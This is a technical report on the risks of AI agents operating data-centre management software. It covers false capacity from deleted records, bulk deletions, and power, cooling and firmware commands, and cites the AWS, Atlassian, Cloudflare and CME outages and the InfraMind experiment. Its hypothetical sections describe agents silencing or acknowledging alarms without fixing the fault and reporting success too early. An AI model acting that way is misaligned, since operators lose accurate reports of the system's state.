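Suppose each of the two feeds to rack 14 can carry 10 kilowatts. The rack holds ten servers that draw up to 0.9 kilowatts each, or 9 in total. An agent clearing out old entries deletes the records of two servers that are still running. The software now counts only eight servers and shows 7.2 kilowatts in use and 2.8 free. A planner assigns three new servers to the rack, which need 2.7 kilowatts in total. The recorded total rises to 9.9 kilowatts, just under the limit, but the real total is 11.7.

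After a technician plugs in the new servers, the two feeds share the load, so each carries at most about 5.9 kilowatts and its readings look normal. The problem could stay hidden for months, until somebody shuts down path A for maintenance. Path B then has to carry up to 11.7 kilowatts, and its breaker may cut power to the entire rack.

Let R be the load that remains in the records, D the load of running servers with deleted records, N the load of the new equipment, and C the capacity of one feed. The hidden overload occurs when R + N ≤ C, so the installation looks safe, but R + D + N > C, so one feed can't carry the real load. The error can also build up further upstream, where one panel supplies many racks and each missing record puts the panel's recorded total further below its real load.

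If the planner had assigned the new machines to the positions of servers whose records were deleted, a technician would find the old servers still there. If the rack has other empty positions, the installation goes ahead without a problem. openDCIM can also simulate the loss of a power feed, according to LinuxLinks, but a simulation that relies on the records leaves out any server without a record.

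Live measurements are a better check. openDCIM can poll network-connected power strips, according to SourceForge. At a busy time before the installation, the strips in rack 14 would have shown a combined load of about 9 kilowatts, compared with 7.2 in the records. If the records hold each server's maximum draw, the measured load should normally be below the recorded one, so a higher reading suggests that a record is missing or wrong. Planners still have good reason not to rely on measurements alone, since a server that is idle today may draw much more tomorrow.

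Entries that look like safeguards may have no effect. In NetBox, an open-source product for documenting racks and networks, staff can reserve rack positions for future use, but according to NetBox Labs' *Rack Reservations*, the status of a reservation is for documentation only and does not affect installing devices there. If an agent changed the status to keep equipment out of a full rack, the change would not help unless people read it.

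### Selecting more than intended

One wrongly deleted record may take a few minutes to retype, but management software makes it easy to delete hundreds. In Lenovo's software, a user ticks the boxes next to the devices, clicks "Delete" and clicks "OK", according to Lenovo's *Deleting devices*. Deleting an entity in the hierarchy also deletes the groups and devices beneath it, according to Lenovo's *Hierarchy management*. An agent that selects hall 2 instead of rack 14 would therefore remove every rack in the hall from the records with about the same number of clicks.

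Filters can also lead an agent to delete the wrong records. Lenovo's *Overview* describes a filter that shows only a subset of the devices. Suppose an agent is deleting the records of retired test servers and filters for names that contain "test". The results also include a server called "latest-prices", because "latest" contains "test". If the list has 300 rows and the screen shows 25, all the visible names may look right. Depending on the product, the box at the top of the list may select the 25 visible rows or all 300. In some interfaces, rows also stay selected after the user changes the filter, so the agent may delete devices that are no longer on the screen.

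Similar names can lead an agent to the wrong server even when it selects only one row. "orders-db-01" and "orders-db-10" differ only in the order of two digits, and a company may reuse the same names in several halls. A person who works with these machines every day knows that one of them is important. A serial number or fixed internal ID identifies a server more safely, provided that whoever wrote the instruction took it from the right machine.

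A better confirmation dialog would show how many devices are selected and list them by name and location. Someone who expected to delete three servers would probably stop at "Delete 300 devices?" An operator can also set the expected number in advance and have the software refuse to delete more.

Programs that bypass the user interface can spread an error even faster. In 2022, the API of CERN's openDCIM had no function for bulk updates, so Polok's team wrote such changes directly to the database. This is practical, but a direct write can skip the application's checks. If the condition that selects the rows is wrong, one command can alter thousands of records.

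### Amazon in 2017 and Atlassian in 2022

Two well-known incidents show how far the effects of a mistaken selection can spread. Neither involved an AI agent. In both, staff used established procedures for a task their companies considered routine.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs S3, a storage service that many websites and apps use to hold their files. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes a disruption in its Northern Virginia region on 28 February that year. The S3 team was investigating why the billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member following a written procedure entered a command to remove a few servers, but one input was wrong and the command removed many more.

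Some of these servers supported the index subsystem, which tracks the location of every stored object in the region. Others supported the placement subsystem, which allocates space for new objects. Both subsystems had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't handle requests in the meantime. This also disrupted other AWS services in the region that relied on S3, and new virtual servers couldn't start. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update individual services' entries on its public status page, because the page's administration console depended on S3.

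S3 began to serve some requests again at 12:26 and was operating normally by 13:54, a little over four hours after the command, although some other services needed more time to clear their backlogs. AWS had designed S3 to cope with the loss of significant capacity, and its staff routinely removed and replaced servers. But they hadn't fully restarted these subsystems in the larger regions for many years, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. A small removal would have been easy to reverse, but one this large required a recovery process that the staff had hardly practised.

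AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also started checking its other tools for similar protection and brought forward work to divide the index subsystem into smaller parts. The minimum-capacity rule is especially relevant to agents because it works regardless of what caused the wrong input. A DCIM product could similarly block the deletion of a server's record while the server's outlets are still supplying current.

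Atlassian, the company behind the project-management software Jira, had a much longer outage in April 2022. It wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites, but the team that requested the deletion supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of those of the app. The programming interface accepted either kind of ID and gave no warning about whether it was going to delete an app or a site. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers (Atlassian, 2022).

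Several checks had failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers examined how the script made its requests but didn't verify the IDs. A test in a separate environment couldn't expose the problem because the IDs didn't exist there. The script had also worked on 30 live sites, but the team had obtained the correct IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding. The trial run therefore gave staff confidence in the script but didn't test the list they used next. In an earlier statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), Atlassian also said that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, and that staff ran it in the wrong mode.

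Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, since the deletions went through a standard workflow. The first customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still running, but Atlassian didn't connect the complaint to the script until 08:53. The script deleted the sites one after another, so a faster response could have saved some of them. It also deleted contact details and the site addresses that the normal support form required, so many affected customers couldn't use the form to report the problem.

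Atlassian had backups and could restore one site, but had no process for restoring hundreds at once. Its first method created new sites with new IDs, so staff had to update the old IDs wherever other systems had stored them. This method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method reused the old IDs, which cut the work to just over 30 steps and about 12 hours per site. Re-entering a deleted DCIM record could cause the same problem if ticketing or monitoring systems refer to its old ID.

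The last customers regained access on 18 April, almost two weeks after the deletion. Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data. Atlassian initially restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point, but later recovered the missing data.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions and promised to use soft deletes everywhere, introduce them in stages and test the rollback beforehand. In a follow-up that November, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete data and was preparing a 14-day suspension before any site's final deletion. During the suspension, users would be unable to open the site, but its administrators could ask for it to be restored.

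The suspension is a clever design because it makes a mistake obvious while it is still easy to fix. It would work well for a virtual machine that people use every day, but less well for a rack record, because hiding the record affects nobody until somebody needs it. To protect records the same way, an operator would need a waiting period that lasts at least until the next physical check of the racks.

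### Effects and recovery by operation

The table assumes that the operation is a mistake. The means of recovery depend on what the operator has set up beforehand.

| Operation | Immediate effect | Possible delayed effect | Extent | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rack position | The drawing changes; equipment keeps running | A technician disconnects the wrong machine | One server, or two after a swap | Correct the position, ideally after checking the rack; this can't reverse an outage |
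| Clear a server's place in the rack | The device record remains, but the rack drawing shows an empty slot | Planners assign equipment to an occupied slot | One server | Enter the position again |
| Delete a server's record | The entry disappears, perhaps with its connections and alarms | Power looks free, and the rack overloads when it loses one feed | One entry at first, later a whole rack | Soft delete, version history or backup; otherwise inspect the rack and accept the loss of its history |
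| Edit or delete records in bulk | Many entries change at once | Wrong locations and false capacity in many racks | Everything selected, including items off the screen | Selective restoration that preserves later edits |
| Start a decommissioning job | A status changes and staff receive tasks | Staff shut down the server and dispose of its disks | One server and everything on it | Cancel before the physical steps; afterwards, repair each completed step |
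| Delete a virtual machine | Its service stops and its disk files normally disappear | Nobody misses a rarely used machine until its backup expires | One virtual machine | A backup held elsewhere |
| Power off a physical server | Everything on it stops | Work that depends on it fails or builds up | All its virtual machines and services | Switch it on again; unsaved work may be gone |
| Erase or reinstall a physical server | Its services stop and its data disappears | Somebody later needs data that has no other copy | Everything on its local disks | A backup held elsewhere; without one, none |

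## Switching power, changing cooling and updating firmware

A wrong control command acts on equipment within seconds or minutes, whereas a wrong rack record can go unnoticed for months. Control commands are often hard to undo, even though many have an obvious opposite, such as turning an outlet back on. The evidence comes from outages caused by people or faulty equipment, but an agent with the same permissions could send the same commands.

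### Shutting down a server or cutting its power

A forced power-off skips the orderly shutdown in which the operating system saves data still in memory. If an agent forces off the order-database server, every change that existed only in memory disappears. A well-designed database writes each order to a log on disk before confirming it, so it can repair itself at the next start, although this may take a while. Programs without such a log may leave half-written files, which staff can only replace from a backup.

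An agent might force a shutdown because an orderly one seems to have failed. A busy database can take several minutes to shut down, and a program may delay the shutdown by waiting for somebody to answer a dialog box. Meanwhile the management screen shows only that the server is still on. The forced option is often in the same menu, so an agent told to turn the server off can easily try it next. An operator can prevent this by giving the agent's account permission for orderly shutdowns only. This restriction doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong server, because an orderly shutdown also stops the service.

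Switching off a PDU outlet forces off any machine with only one power cord, which is often the case for small network switches. If the PDU's network connection runs through a switch that the agent has just turned off, the agent can't reach the PDU to turn the outlet back on, and somebody has to walk to the rack. Outages linked to PDUs and to single-corded equipment rose significantly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report for the Uptime Institute (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026).

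### How two lightly loaded feeds fail together

Switching off one side of a dual feed is harmless only if the other side can carry the whole load. Suppose feeds A and B to rack 14 can each carry 10 kilowatts, and each now carries 6. Both PDUs show a load of 60%, which looks safe. A technician wants to replace PDU A, so an agent switches it off. The servers now draw all 12 kilowatts from B, so B's breaker trips and the rack loses power.

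The breaker may not trip immediately. A typical breaker cuts off a short circuit in a fraction of a second, but can carry a 20% overload for minutes before it opens. An agent that takes a screenshot ten seconds after switching off A could see every server running, report success and move on to the next rack.

The rule that prevents this follows from adding up the loads. Let L_A and L_B be the loads on the two feeds, and C the load that one feed can safely carry for long periods. While both feeds work, neither is overloaded as long as

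L_A ≤ C and L_B ≤ C,

which allows a total of up to 2C. When A goes off, B has to carry both loads, so it stays on only if

L_A + L_B ≤ C.

The total load must therefore stay within the safe limit of a single feed. If the two feeds have different limits, the lower limit applies, because either feed may fail.

C is normally lower than the rating printed on the breaker. Engineers in North America commonly limit continuous loads to 80% of that rating, so C would be 8 kilowatts for a 10-kilowatt feed. The two feeds to rack 14 should then carry at most 8 kilowatts together, or about 4 each. They were carrying 6 each, so the rack had lost its redundancy before the agent did anything, and an alarm set to 80% on each PDU would not have sounded.

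Before switching off a feed, an agent (or better, a fixed rule in the software) should add the readings from the two feeds rather than double one of them, because servers don't always split their load evenly. It should use the highest load of a normal week, since a rack that passes the test at three in the morning may fail it at noon. If the agent is switching off feeds to more than one rack, the same inequality has to hold upstream at the panel and the UPS. Measured loads are safer to use than recorded ones, because a deleted record can make a full feed look partly free.

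Turning A back on could trip it as well. B's breaker is open, and somebody usually has to reset it by hand, so A alone would have to supply the whole rack while all the servers start at once. It is safer to switch off most of the outlets, restore A, and bring the servers back in small groups while somebody looks at B.

Cloudflare, an internet services company, lost both power paths to a data centre in Portland, Oregon, on 26 March 2024. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, in *Major data center power failure (again)*, four switchboards belonging to Flexential, which runs the building, failed at about the same time. An initial assessment found that somebody had set the breakers to trip at too low a current for the equipment they supplied. When one or more tripped, the remaining switchboards failed in a cascade. Nobody had switched off a feed by command, but the case shows why C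 has to come from the actual breaker settings, because a calculation based on the planned capacity would have found nothing wrong.

### Bypassing a UPS or changing the power source

Technicians put a UPS into bypass when they need to service it or when it breaks. The bypass connects the servers directly to the incoming supply, so they keep running, but without batteries to cover an interruption. A dip in the mains that the UPS would have absorbed can restart every server on that supply.

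Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a research centre in New York State, used the bypass after a blown inverter disabled one of its UPS units. Staff connected the affected PDUs directly to the utility supply, and noted that a significant "blip" could take the IT systems offline. The UPS failure had also caused all the chillers and water pumps to shut down, for reasons the staff hadn't yet established, and the data centre overheated. An agent that considered only the servers connected to the UPS would have missed the failure's effect on cooling.

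Leaving bypass is normally simple once the UPS works and its batteries have charged. The danger is that somebody forgets to do it, or bypasses the UPS units on both power paths at once. Bypassing the UPS on path A is reasonable if path B still has a working one. But an agent given a list of ten UPS units to prepare for servicing may work through it in order and leave some racks with no battery protection on either path.

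A transfer switch usually moves the load between the mains and the generators automatically, but staff can also operate it, for example to test the generators. If an agent selects a generator that hasn't started or can't take the load, the UPS batteries have to power the servers. The agent could reverse its command while the batteries last, if it recognises the problem and the original supply is available.

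An agent may have less time on battery power than the management screen shows. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes an earlier power failure at the same Portland building. An electrical fault had shut down the remaining mains feed and the generators. The batteries were supposed to last about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after four. Flexential got the generators running again about an hour after the outage began. Its employees told Cloudflare unofficially that somebody had to restart them by hand, that the building's access control system had no battery supply, and that the technician on duty had been in the job for a week. Flexential hadn't confirmed this account when Prince wrote, but if it is correct, no command from a management screen could have restored the power.

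### How fast a hall heats up

Raising a cooling setpoint by a degree or two saves energy and usually does no harm. An agent might make a larger error, such as typing 32 instead of 22 or entering a Fahrenheit figure in a Celsius field. The effects take longer to show than those of a power failure, because the hall has to warm up first. Setting the temperature too low can also cause trouble, because moisture condenses on surfaces colder than the dew point of the air.

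Stopping a pump or closing a valve is more dangerous because it can remove the cooling entirely. In October 2023, a contractor working on a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore sent an incorrect signal that closed the valves from the chilled-water buffer tanks, according to TechSpot. The servers of two banks, DBS and Citibank, overheated and shut down. Fintech News Singapore's *810,000 Failed Logins, 2.5M Transactions Affected by DBS and Citi’s Service Disruption* (2023) reports that the disruption lasted almost 14 hours and affected about 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions. This is the closest known precedent for a wrong click by an agent, because the valves worked properly and the mistake was in the signal.

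A simple energy balance gives a sense of how little time there may be. If all cooling stops and the heat goes into the air of the hall, the temperature rises at a rate of

dT/dt = P/(mc),

where P is the heat output of the equipment in watts, m is the mass of the air in kilograms, and c is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. For air, c is about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree. A hall with 1 megawatt of equipment and 600 kilograms of air, which is about 500 cubic metres, would warm by

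1,000,000/(600 × 1,005) ≈ 1.7 °C per second.

At that rate it would go from 25 to 45 °C in 12 seconds.

Real halls warm more slowly because the servers, racks, floor and walls also absorb heat. If 20 tonnes of steel warm up along with the air, the steel absorbs roughly 16 times as much heat per degree as the air does, given its specific heat of about 490 joules per kilogram per degree. The temperature then rises by just under 6 °C a minute, so a 20-degree rise takes about three and a half minutes. The rate for air alone is an upper bound only for the hall's average temperature, because a server that draws in its own hot exhaust can overheat well before the rest of the hall.

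Water holds much more heat than air, but a liquid cooling system can use that capacity only while the water keeps moving. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, 1 megawatt of heat spreads through all the water in the circuit. With 5,000 kilograms of water, the temperature rises by about 3 °C a minute. If the pumps stop instead, each processor heats only the coolant and metal next to it. A 1-kilowatt processor with 100 grams of still water and half a kilogram of copper would warm by about 1.6 °C per second, and could go from 60 to 100 °C in under half a minute. Processors that get too hot slow down and eventually switch themselves off, which protects the hardware but not the service. An agent that mistakenly stops a pump instead of a chiller could therefore leave staff with seconds to respond rather than minutes.

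These estimates use invented masses, and people in the industry disagree about how quickly real halls heat up. Upsite Technologies' *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* reports claims ranging from shutdown temperatures within five or six seconds to no thermal runaway at all. Upsite, which sells airflow-management products, says that empirical studies show a rapid rise, and that a high ceiling, plenty of metal surface, hot-air containment and lower equipment density slow it more effectively than colder supply air. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* compares an unregulated chiller-pump failure with one that staff managed by hand, and uses the same kind of energy balance to estimate the average temperature rise.

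An operator can get a better figure by testing its own site. The engineering consultancy Cundall simulated one chilled-water system, and the simulated water temperatures matched measurements from a live test of a mains failure in October 2025 to within 0.2 °C. A safety case could use a time obtained this way, but the work would need repeating after a major change in the load.

Staff may also reduce cooling on purpose and misjudge the result. After Hurricane Sandy cut the mains supply in Lower Manhattan in 2012, the data-centre operator Zayo had trouble with its generators and shut down part of its cooling to reduce their load. According to Engineered Systems, temperatures inside then rose above 100 °F (38 °C). An agent told to save power could shut down cooling in the same way without recognising that this is an emergency measure.

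### When the cure makes the cooling worse

Reopening a valve or restarting a pump doesn't immediately return a hall to its earlier temperature. Chillers need time to restart. The servers and walls also absorb heat while the cooling is off and release it after the cooling returns, according to a white paper hosted by Sustainability Matters. An agent that sees the temperature is still high may conclude that its correction failed and try something else.

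In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on the markets of CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, for more than ten hours, although the building never lost power. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors didn't follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. CME said that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, and several chillers eventually failed.

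Carrier Management (2025) adds details from a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed. The staff had switched the towers to a new operating mode the day before, so the harm took hours to appear. The site was about two decades old and, according to industry executives, lacked basic automatic temperature controls that could have overridden a human lapse. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against using it because, based on the information it had, it expected a short outage. An agent that reported too short a recovery time could encourage the same decision.

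Some controls also help one group of machines at the expense of another. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) tests AI controllers on a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The controllers, some of them language models, set the coolant temperature, pump flow and valve openings for groups of servers. Within a cabinet, the valve openings must add up to a fixed total, so opening one further leaves less coolant for the other groups. An agent that responds to an overheating alarm by opening the nearest valve could therefore cause another group to overheat. LC-Opt runs entirely in simulation, and its controllers optimise a narrow set of numbers instead of clicking through a management console.

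### Updating firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device, such as the program that runs a PDU's network connection or a server's management controller. An update usually writes a new version to the device's memory and restarts the device. If the power fails during the write, or the wrong file is installed, the device may not start again. Unlike with most control commands, cancelling an update during the write can do more damage than letting it finish.

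A successful update can cause harm too. The device may restart at a bad moment, or return to factory settings and lose its alarm thresholds or network address. A UPS may have to go into bypass during the update. A new version may also contain a fault that appears only weeks later. If an agent has by then updated the PDUs on both path A and path B, both paths have the fault and the dual feed no longer protects against it.

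How an operator can recover from a bad firmware update depends on the device. Some devices keep the previous version in a second area of memory and can start from it. Others need a technician with a cable, and a few need replacing. Manufacturers sometimes block a return to older versions so that attackers can't bring back a security hole that an update closed. An operator should find out which recovery options a device has, and whether it blocks older versions, before an agent starts an update. The operator should also have the agent update one device on one path, then wait before touching the other path.

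Donnellan and colleagues' outage analysis suggests that this caution about faulty software is justified. Of the 74 respondents who had major outages due to IT systems or software, 53% named firmware or software faults as one of the most common causes, slightly more than named configuration and change management. The category covers all kinds of defects, so the figure doesn't measure how often updates go wrong.

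### Silencing alarms

Silencing an alarm can leave staff too little time to prevent an outage, even though it doesn't affect the equipment itself. Management software often lets a user acknowledge an alarm, which tells colleagues that somebody is looking into it, mute its sound, turn off its notifications, or raise the threshold so that it doesn't trigger. An agent told to "clear the alarms" could do any of these and leave a clean screen without fixing the fault.

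Acknowledging an alarm is often the most misleading action, because it normally means that a person has taken responsibility. If an agent acknowledges a high-temperature alarm in hall 2 and does nothing more, the night shift will reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Changing a threshold is the hardest to notice afterwards, since the alarm still appears in the list of active protections. Staff can easily reverse either action in the software, but they cannot recover the warning time lost before they do.

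In the 2023 Portland failure, Flexential lost one mains feed at 08:50 UTC and started its generators, but didn't tell Cloudflare, whose monitoring couldn't detect the change of power source. Cloudflare first learned of a problem at 11:44, when its routers went offline. Prince says that with a warning, the company would have assigned a team to watch the site and moved important services elsewhere. A warning at 08:50 would have given it almost three hours to do this. Nobody had silenced an alarm, but silencing one would have deprived Cloudflare of a warning in the same way.

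### Danger to people doing maintenance

The most dangerous power command an agent can give may be one that turns equipment on. A technician who has switched off a panel to replace a part may have bare conductors within reach. If someone energises the panel remotely, the current can kill the technician, or an electrical arc can cause severe burns. Starting a pump or fan remotely can injure someone whose hands are inside it.

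Electricians prevent this with a procedure called lockout. The technician opens the switch that isolates the equipment, fits a padlock so that nobody can close it, attaches a tag with their name, and tests that the conductors are dead before touching them. If several people work on the equipment, each fits their own lock. Each person keeps their own key and removes their lock only after finishing the work, so nobody else can restore the power in the mistaken belief that the job is done.

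An "off" status in management software is not a substitute for physically isolating the power. The status may come from an old sensor reading or the wrong PDU, and a remote command can turn the power back on at any time. An "under maintenance" note doesn't prevent this unless the software blocks commands while the note is in place. Switching off one outlet of a dual-feed server leaves the machine live through its other cord.

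UPS batteries stay charged, and therefore dangerous, after an electrician isolates the mains. Donnellan and colleagues list a 2025 fire at a South Korean government facility that began when a lithium-ion battery overheated uncontrollably during removal. The fire injured staff and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. People were working next to equipment that a management screen may show as out of service, although no remote command caused the fire.

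Energising a circuit can injure or kill anyone touching the conductor, yet the usual test counts the command as easy to reverse because the agent can switch the circuit off a second later. The agent also can't see who is in the room, so its permission to turn equipment on should depend on a physical lock or on confirmation from people at the site.

### Why switching back on is not an undo

Equipment briefly draws more current when it is switched on than it does in normal use, a surge called inrush current. The power supplies in servers contain capacitors that charge in the first few thousandths of a second, and large motors in pumps and chillers can draw several times their normal current for seconds. Hundreds of servers starting together may trip a breaker that can carry their normal load. Many switched PDUs can turn on their outlets at intervals to avoid this.

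Servers also have to start in the right sequence. If the order database starts before its storage system is ready, it may fail to start or start with errors, and the website that depends on it will then fail too. Cooling has to come back before most of the computers do. At Brookhaven, staff restarted the chillers and pumps after the power returned, and started the IT equipment only when both power and cooling were available.

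Restoring power can damage equipment, as it did in the British Airways outage of May 2017. The airline said that a data centre near Heathrow lost all power, which then returned "in an uncontrolled way" and physically damaged servers, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017). The failure stranded 75,000 passengers. Willie Walsh, who ran the airline's parent company, later said that an engineer had disconnected the UPS, according to Skift (2017).

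Walsh also said, according to DatacenterDynamics, that the engineer reconnected the supply minutes later and had no authority to do what he did. Walsh could understand how somebody might disconnect power by mistake, but found it hard to see how they could make a mistake in reconnecting it. An agent that assumed it could undo a disconnection simply by reversing it might also restore the power as fast as possible.

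British Airways' *Annual Report and Accounts* for 2017 confirms a power failure at the primary data centre and says the airline began a programme to improve its power and IT resilience. The airline recorded £56 million in additional compensation and baggage claims. BTW Media, in a later reconstruction, found no published independent investigation, so the only sources for the engineer's actions and the exact switching sequence are company statements. It is also unclear why the airline's second data centre didn't take over. The case is good evidence that an uncontrolled restart can be worse than the original interruption, but it doesn't establish which electrical effect destroyed the servers.

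Cloudflare published a fuller account of its restart in 2023. Flexential began restoring power one circuit at a time to avoid overloading the system, then found that the breakers for Cloudflare's circuits were faulty and that it didn't have enough spares. Clean power returned at 22:48 UTC, about 11 hours after the outage began. Prince then sent most of his tired staff to rest until the morning, which delayed the recovery but in his view made further mistakes less likely.

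The next day, the staff didn't know what state the servers were in, because the power had probably gone on and off several times, so they decided to rebuild everything from scratch. Rebuilding the servers that hold the configuration of all the others took three hours. Each of the thousands of remaining machines took between ten minutes and two hours, and many could be rebuilt at the same time, but some had to wait for others. Cloudflare restored its last services at 04:25 on 4 November, almost 30 hours after it had clean power again, and some log data was permanently lost.

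In March 2024, the company's main services were working again within minutes of the power failure because other data centres took over automatically. Restarting the Portland site still took about ten hours. Prince and colleagues credit months of preparation, including a February test in which they deliberately cut off the site. An operator that lets an agent switch power could run the same kind of test beforehand to find out how long recovery from an outage would take.

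### What the outage surveys show

Half of the 754 operators in the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey had an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one in ten of the reported outages was rated serious or severe. Power was clearly the leading cause, named by 45% of respondents for their most recent impactful outage, compared with 54% a year earlier. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that investment in electrical equipment and monitoring may partly explain the fall. But only 96 people answered the question, and even for a random sample of that size the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. That is about as large as the fall, so the survey can't show whether power is becoming safer.

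In a separate survey in early 2026, 129 respondents each chose up to three of the most common causes of major power-related outages. UPS failures came first with 39%, followed by transfer switches, such as those between mains and generator (34%), generators (28%) and PDUs (19%). Data centres rely on these devices to keep running when something else breaks, which is a reason to be especially careful about letting an agent operate them.

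Mistakes are also expensive. Of the respondents who estimated the cost of their latest major outage in 2025, 57% put it above $100,000 and 20% above $1 million, including direct costs, lost opportunities and damage to reputation.

Among 199 respondents who described how human error had contributed to their outages, 59% named staff failing to follow procedures. This supports using agents less than it seems to, because although software doesn't get tired or skip a step to finish a shift early, a language model can still skip steps. Following a procedure also doesn't prevent every error. The Amazon employee who took down S3 in 2017 entered the wrong input while following an established procedure. Respondents also named incorrect procedures as a common problem, and an agent that followed those perfectly would repeat the error every time. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis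 Report 2026* (2026) warns that more automation can cause different kinds of problems.

The surveys rely on what respondents remember and are willing to report, and their answers may vary with their jobs. Uptime rates the accuracy of its surveys as fair to good. It rates the accuracy of public reports as poor because the media mostly cover large failures at well-known companies. Uptime's most detailed incident records come from members under a confidentiality agreement. None of these sources shows how often staff switched a feed or changed a setpoint without trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate the risk of a single command.

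Uptime's classification of causes could also hide an agent's part in an outage. Uptime usually treats human error as a contributing factor, so if a mistake during maintenance makes a UPS fail, the outage normally counts as a power problem. Uptime would probably put an outage that began with an agent's wrong click on the same UPS in that category too, unless the operator had logged the agent's commands and somebody checked the log.

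## The InfraMind experiment: teaching an agent to use data-centre software

Lin and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, built InfraMind, a system that practises on a management program inside a virtual machine, stores what it learns, and uses these notes when given a task. Their 2025 test is still the best direct evidence of how well GUI agents handle DCIM software, but it measures whether the agent finishes its tasks, which is only part of what a safety case needs.

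### Learning what the buttons do

InfraMind starts by clicking through the software systematically. At each screen it repeats the following steps.

1. The system saves a snapshot of the virtual machine, for example with the overview of hall 2 open.
2. The agent clicks one element, such as an unlabelled icon in the sidebar.
3. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, compares the screens before and after the click and describes what the element does, for instance "opens the list of alarms".
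4. The system records the first screen, the click, the second screen and the description.
5. It restores the snapshot, which brings back the overview of hall 2, and the agent clicks the next element.

If a click leads to a new screen, the system adds that screen to a list and explores it later in the same way. It can explore breadth-first, finishing one level before starting the next, or depth-first, following one path as far as it goes. The published pseudocode doesn't show how the system gets back to a listed screen after a rollback. Presumably it repeats the clicks or saves another snapshot on the way.

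Exploring the software this way could take a very long time. If every screen had 30 elements and every click led to a new screen, exploring three levels would take 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930 clicks. Real software has far fewer distinct screens, because many clicks lead back to one already visited. Lin and colleagues don't report how many clicks their exploration took or how long it ran.

InfraMind uses the descriptions as icon captions to retrain the model that captions each element on the screen, and also stores them with the icon images in a database. When an icon later appears on the screen, the system finds the most similar stored image and uses its caption. This should help with EcoStruxure IT's confusing sidebar.

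The agent can only learn about elements that its recognition software finds, and Lin and colleagues concede that this software misses some buttons and text boxes. The system also skips anything that resembles an entry on a blacklist of dangerous buttons. This is sensible, but it means the agent gets no practice at this stage with the operations that need the most care.

### Routes and a map of the screens

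An agent that recognises every icon may still not know how to get from the home page to rack 14. In a second stage, InfraMind writes a summary of the software, makes up typical tasks and tries to complete them in the virtual machine. It saves the click sequences that work and merges those that begin the same way into a tree. The home page is the root, each branch is an action, and each end point is a completed task. For example, the routes to data centres DC1 and DC2 share a first branch, a click on "United States".

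When a person assigns a real task, the system finds similar tasks in the tree and turns the shortest successful route into a plan, which another component can adjust during the run. In a demonstration on openDCIM, InfraMind went straight to the right data centre through "United States", while UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance agent that hadn't built up this knowledge, searched the interface and failed to find it.

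Lin and colleagues don't explain how the system decides that a practice attempt has succeeded. If the agent judges its own attempts, it could store a wrong route and then follow it every time. Even a correct route has to be adapted to each new task. Suppose the agent learned to delete a server's record by practising on "orders-db-01", and now has to delete the record for "orders-db-10". If it follows the route correctly but doesn't change the name, it could delete the wrong record.

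InfraMind also builds a map of the software, in which each screen is a point and each click is a link to another screen. It stores a written description of each screen and a numerical summary of its image. The agent finds its position by comparing the current screen with the stored ones, and can then plan a route or resume an interrupted task.

This is a reasonable substitute for a web address, but relying on similarity to identify a location is risky when racks in different halls look almost identical. Confusing two such screens does no harm while the agent is learning what the buttons do, but could be disastrous when it is about to press one. Lin and colleagues say their method reliably tells very similar screens apart, but they don't report a separate test of this.

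### Giving the notes to a smaller model

Many management systems run on networks with no internet connection, so an agent can't send its screenshots to a model in the cloud. InfraMind therefore uses a large model to explore the software and a small one to carry out tasks. The tests used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion.

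Lin and colleagues call the transfer "knowledge distillation", which usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. Here the small model mainly looks up captions, routes and a map that the large model produced. This is an advantage for safety because an engineer can read the stored routes and delete bad ones, which can't be done with a model's parameters.

### Twenty tasks on two products

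Lin and colleagues designed ten tasks for openDCIM and ten for EcoStruxure IT. Easy tasks required a single action or a check of information already on the screen, such as whether there were any alerts. Medium tasks required the agent to move through two or three layers of screens. Hard tasks combined several operations, for instance adding or deleting servers in a rack. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a limit of 20 steps, and people judged whether the system ended in the expected state.

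The experiment compared InfraMind with UI-TARS-1.5, Microsoft's OmniTool running GPT-4o, and Agent S2 running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The percentages below correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 30 runs.

| Agent | openDCIM: success | openDCIM: average steps | EcoStruxure IT: success | EcoStruxure IT: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraMind, 32B model | 83.3% (25 runs) | 7.1 | 76.7% (23 runs) | 7.5 |
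| InfraMind, 7B model | 80.0% (24 runs) | 7.5 | 66.7% (20 runs) | 8.6 |
| Agent S2 | 60.0% (18 runs) | 12.9 | 33.3% (10 runs) | 16.2 |
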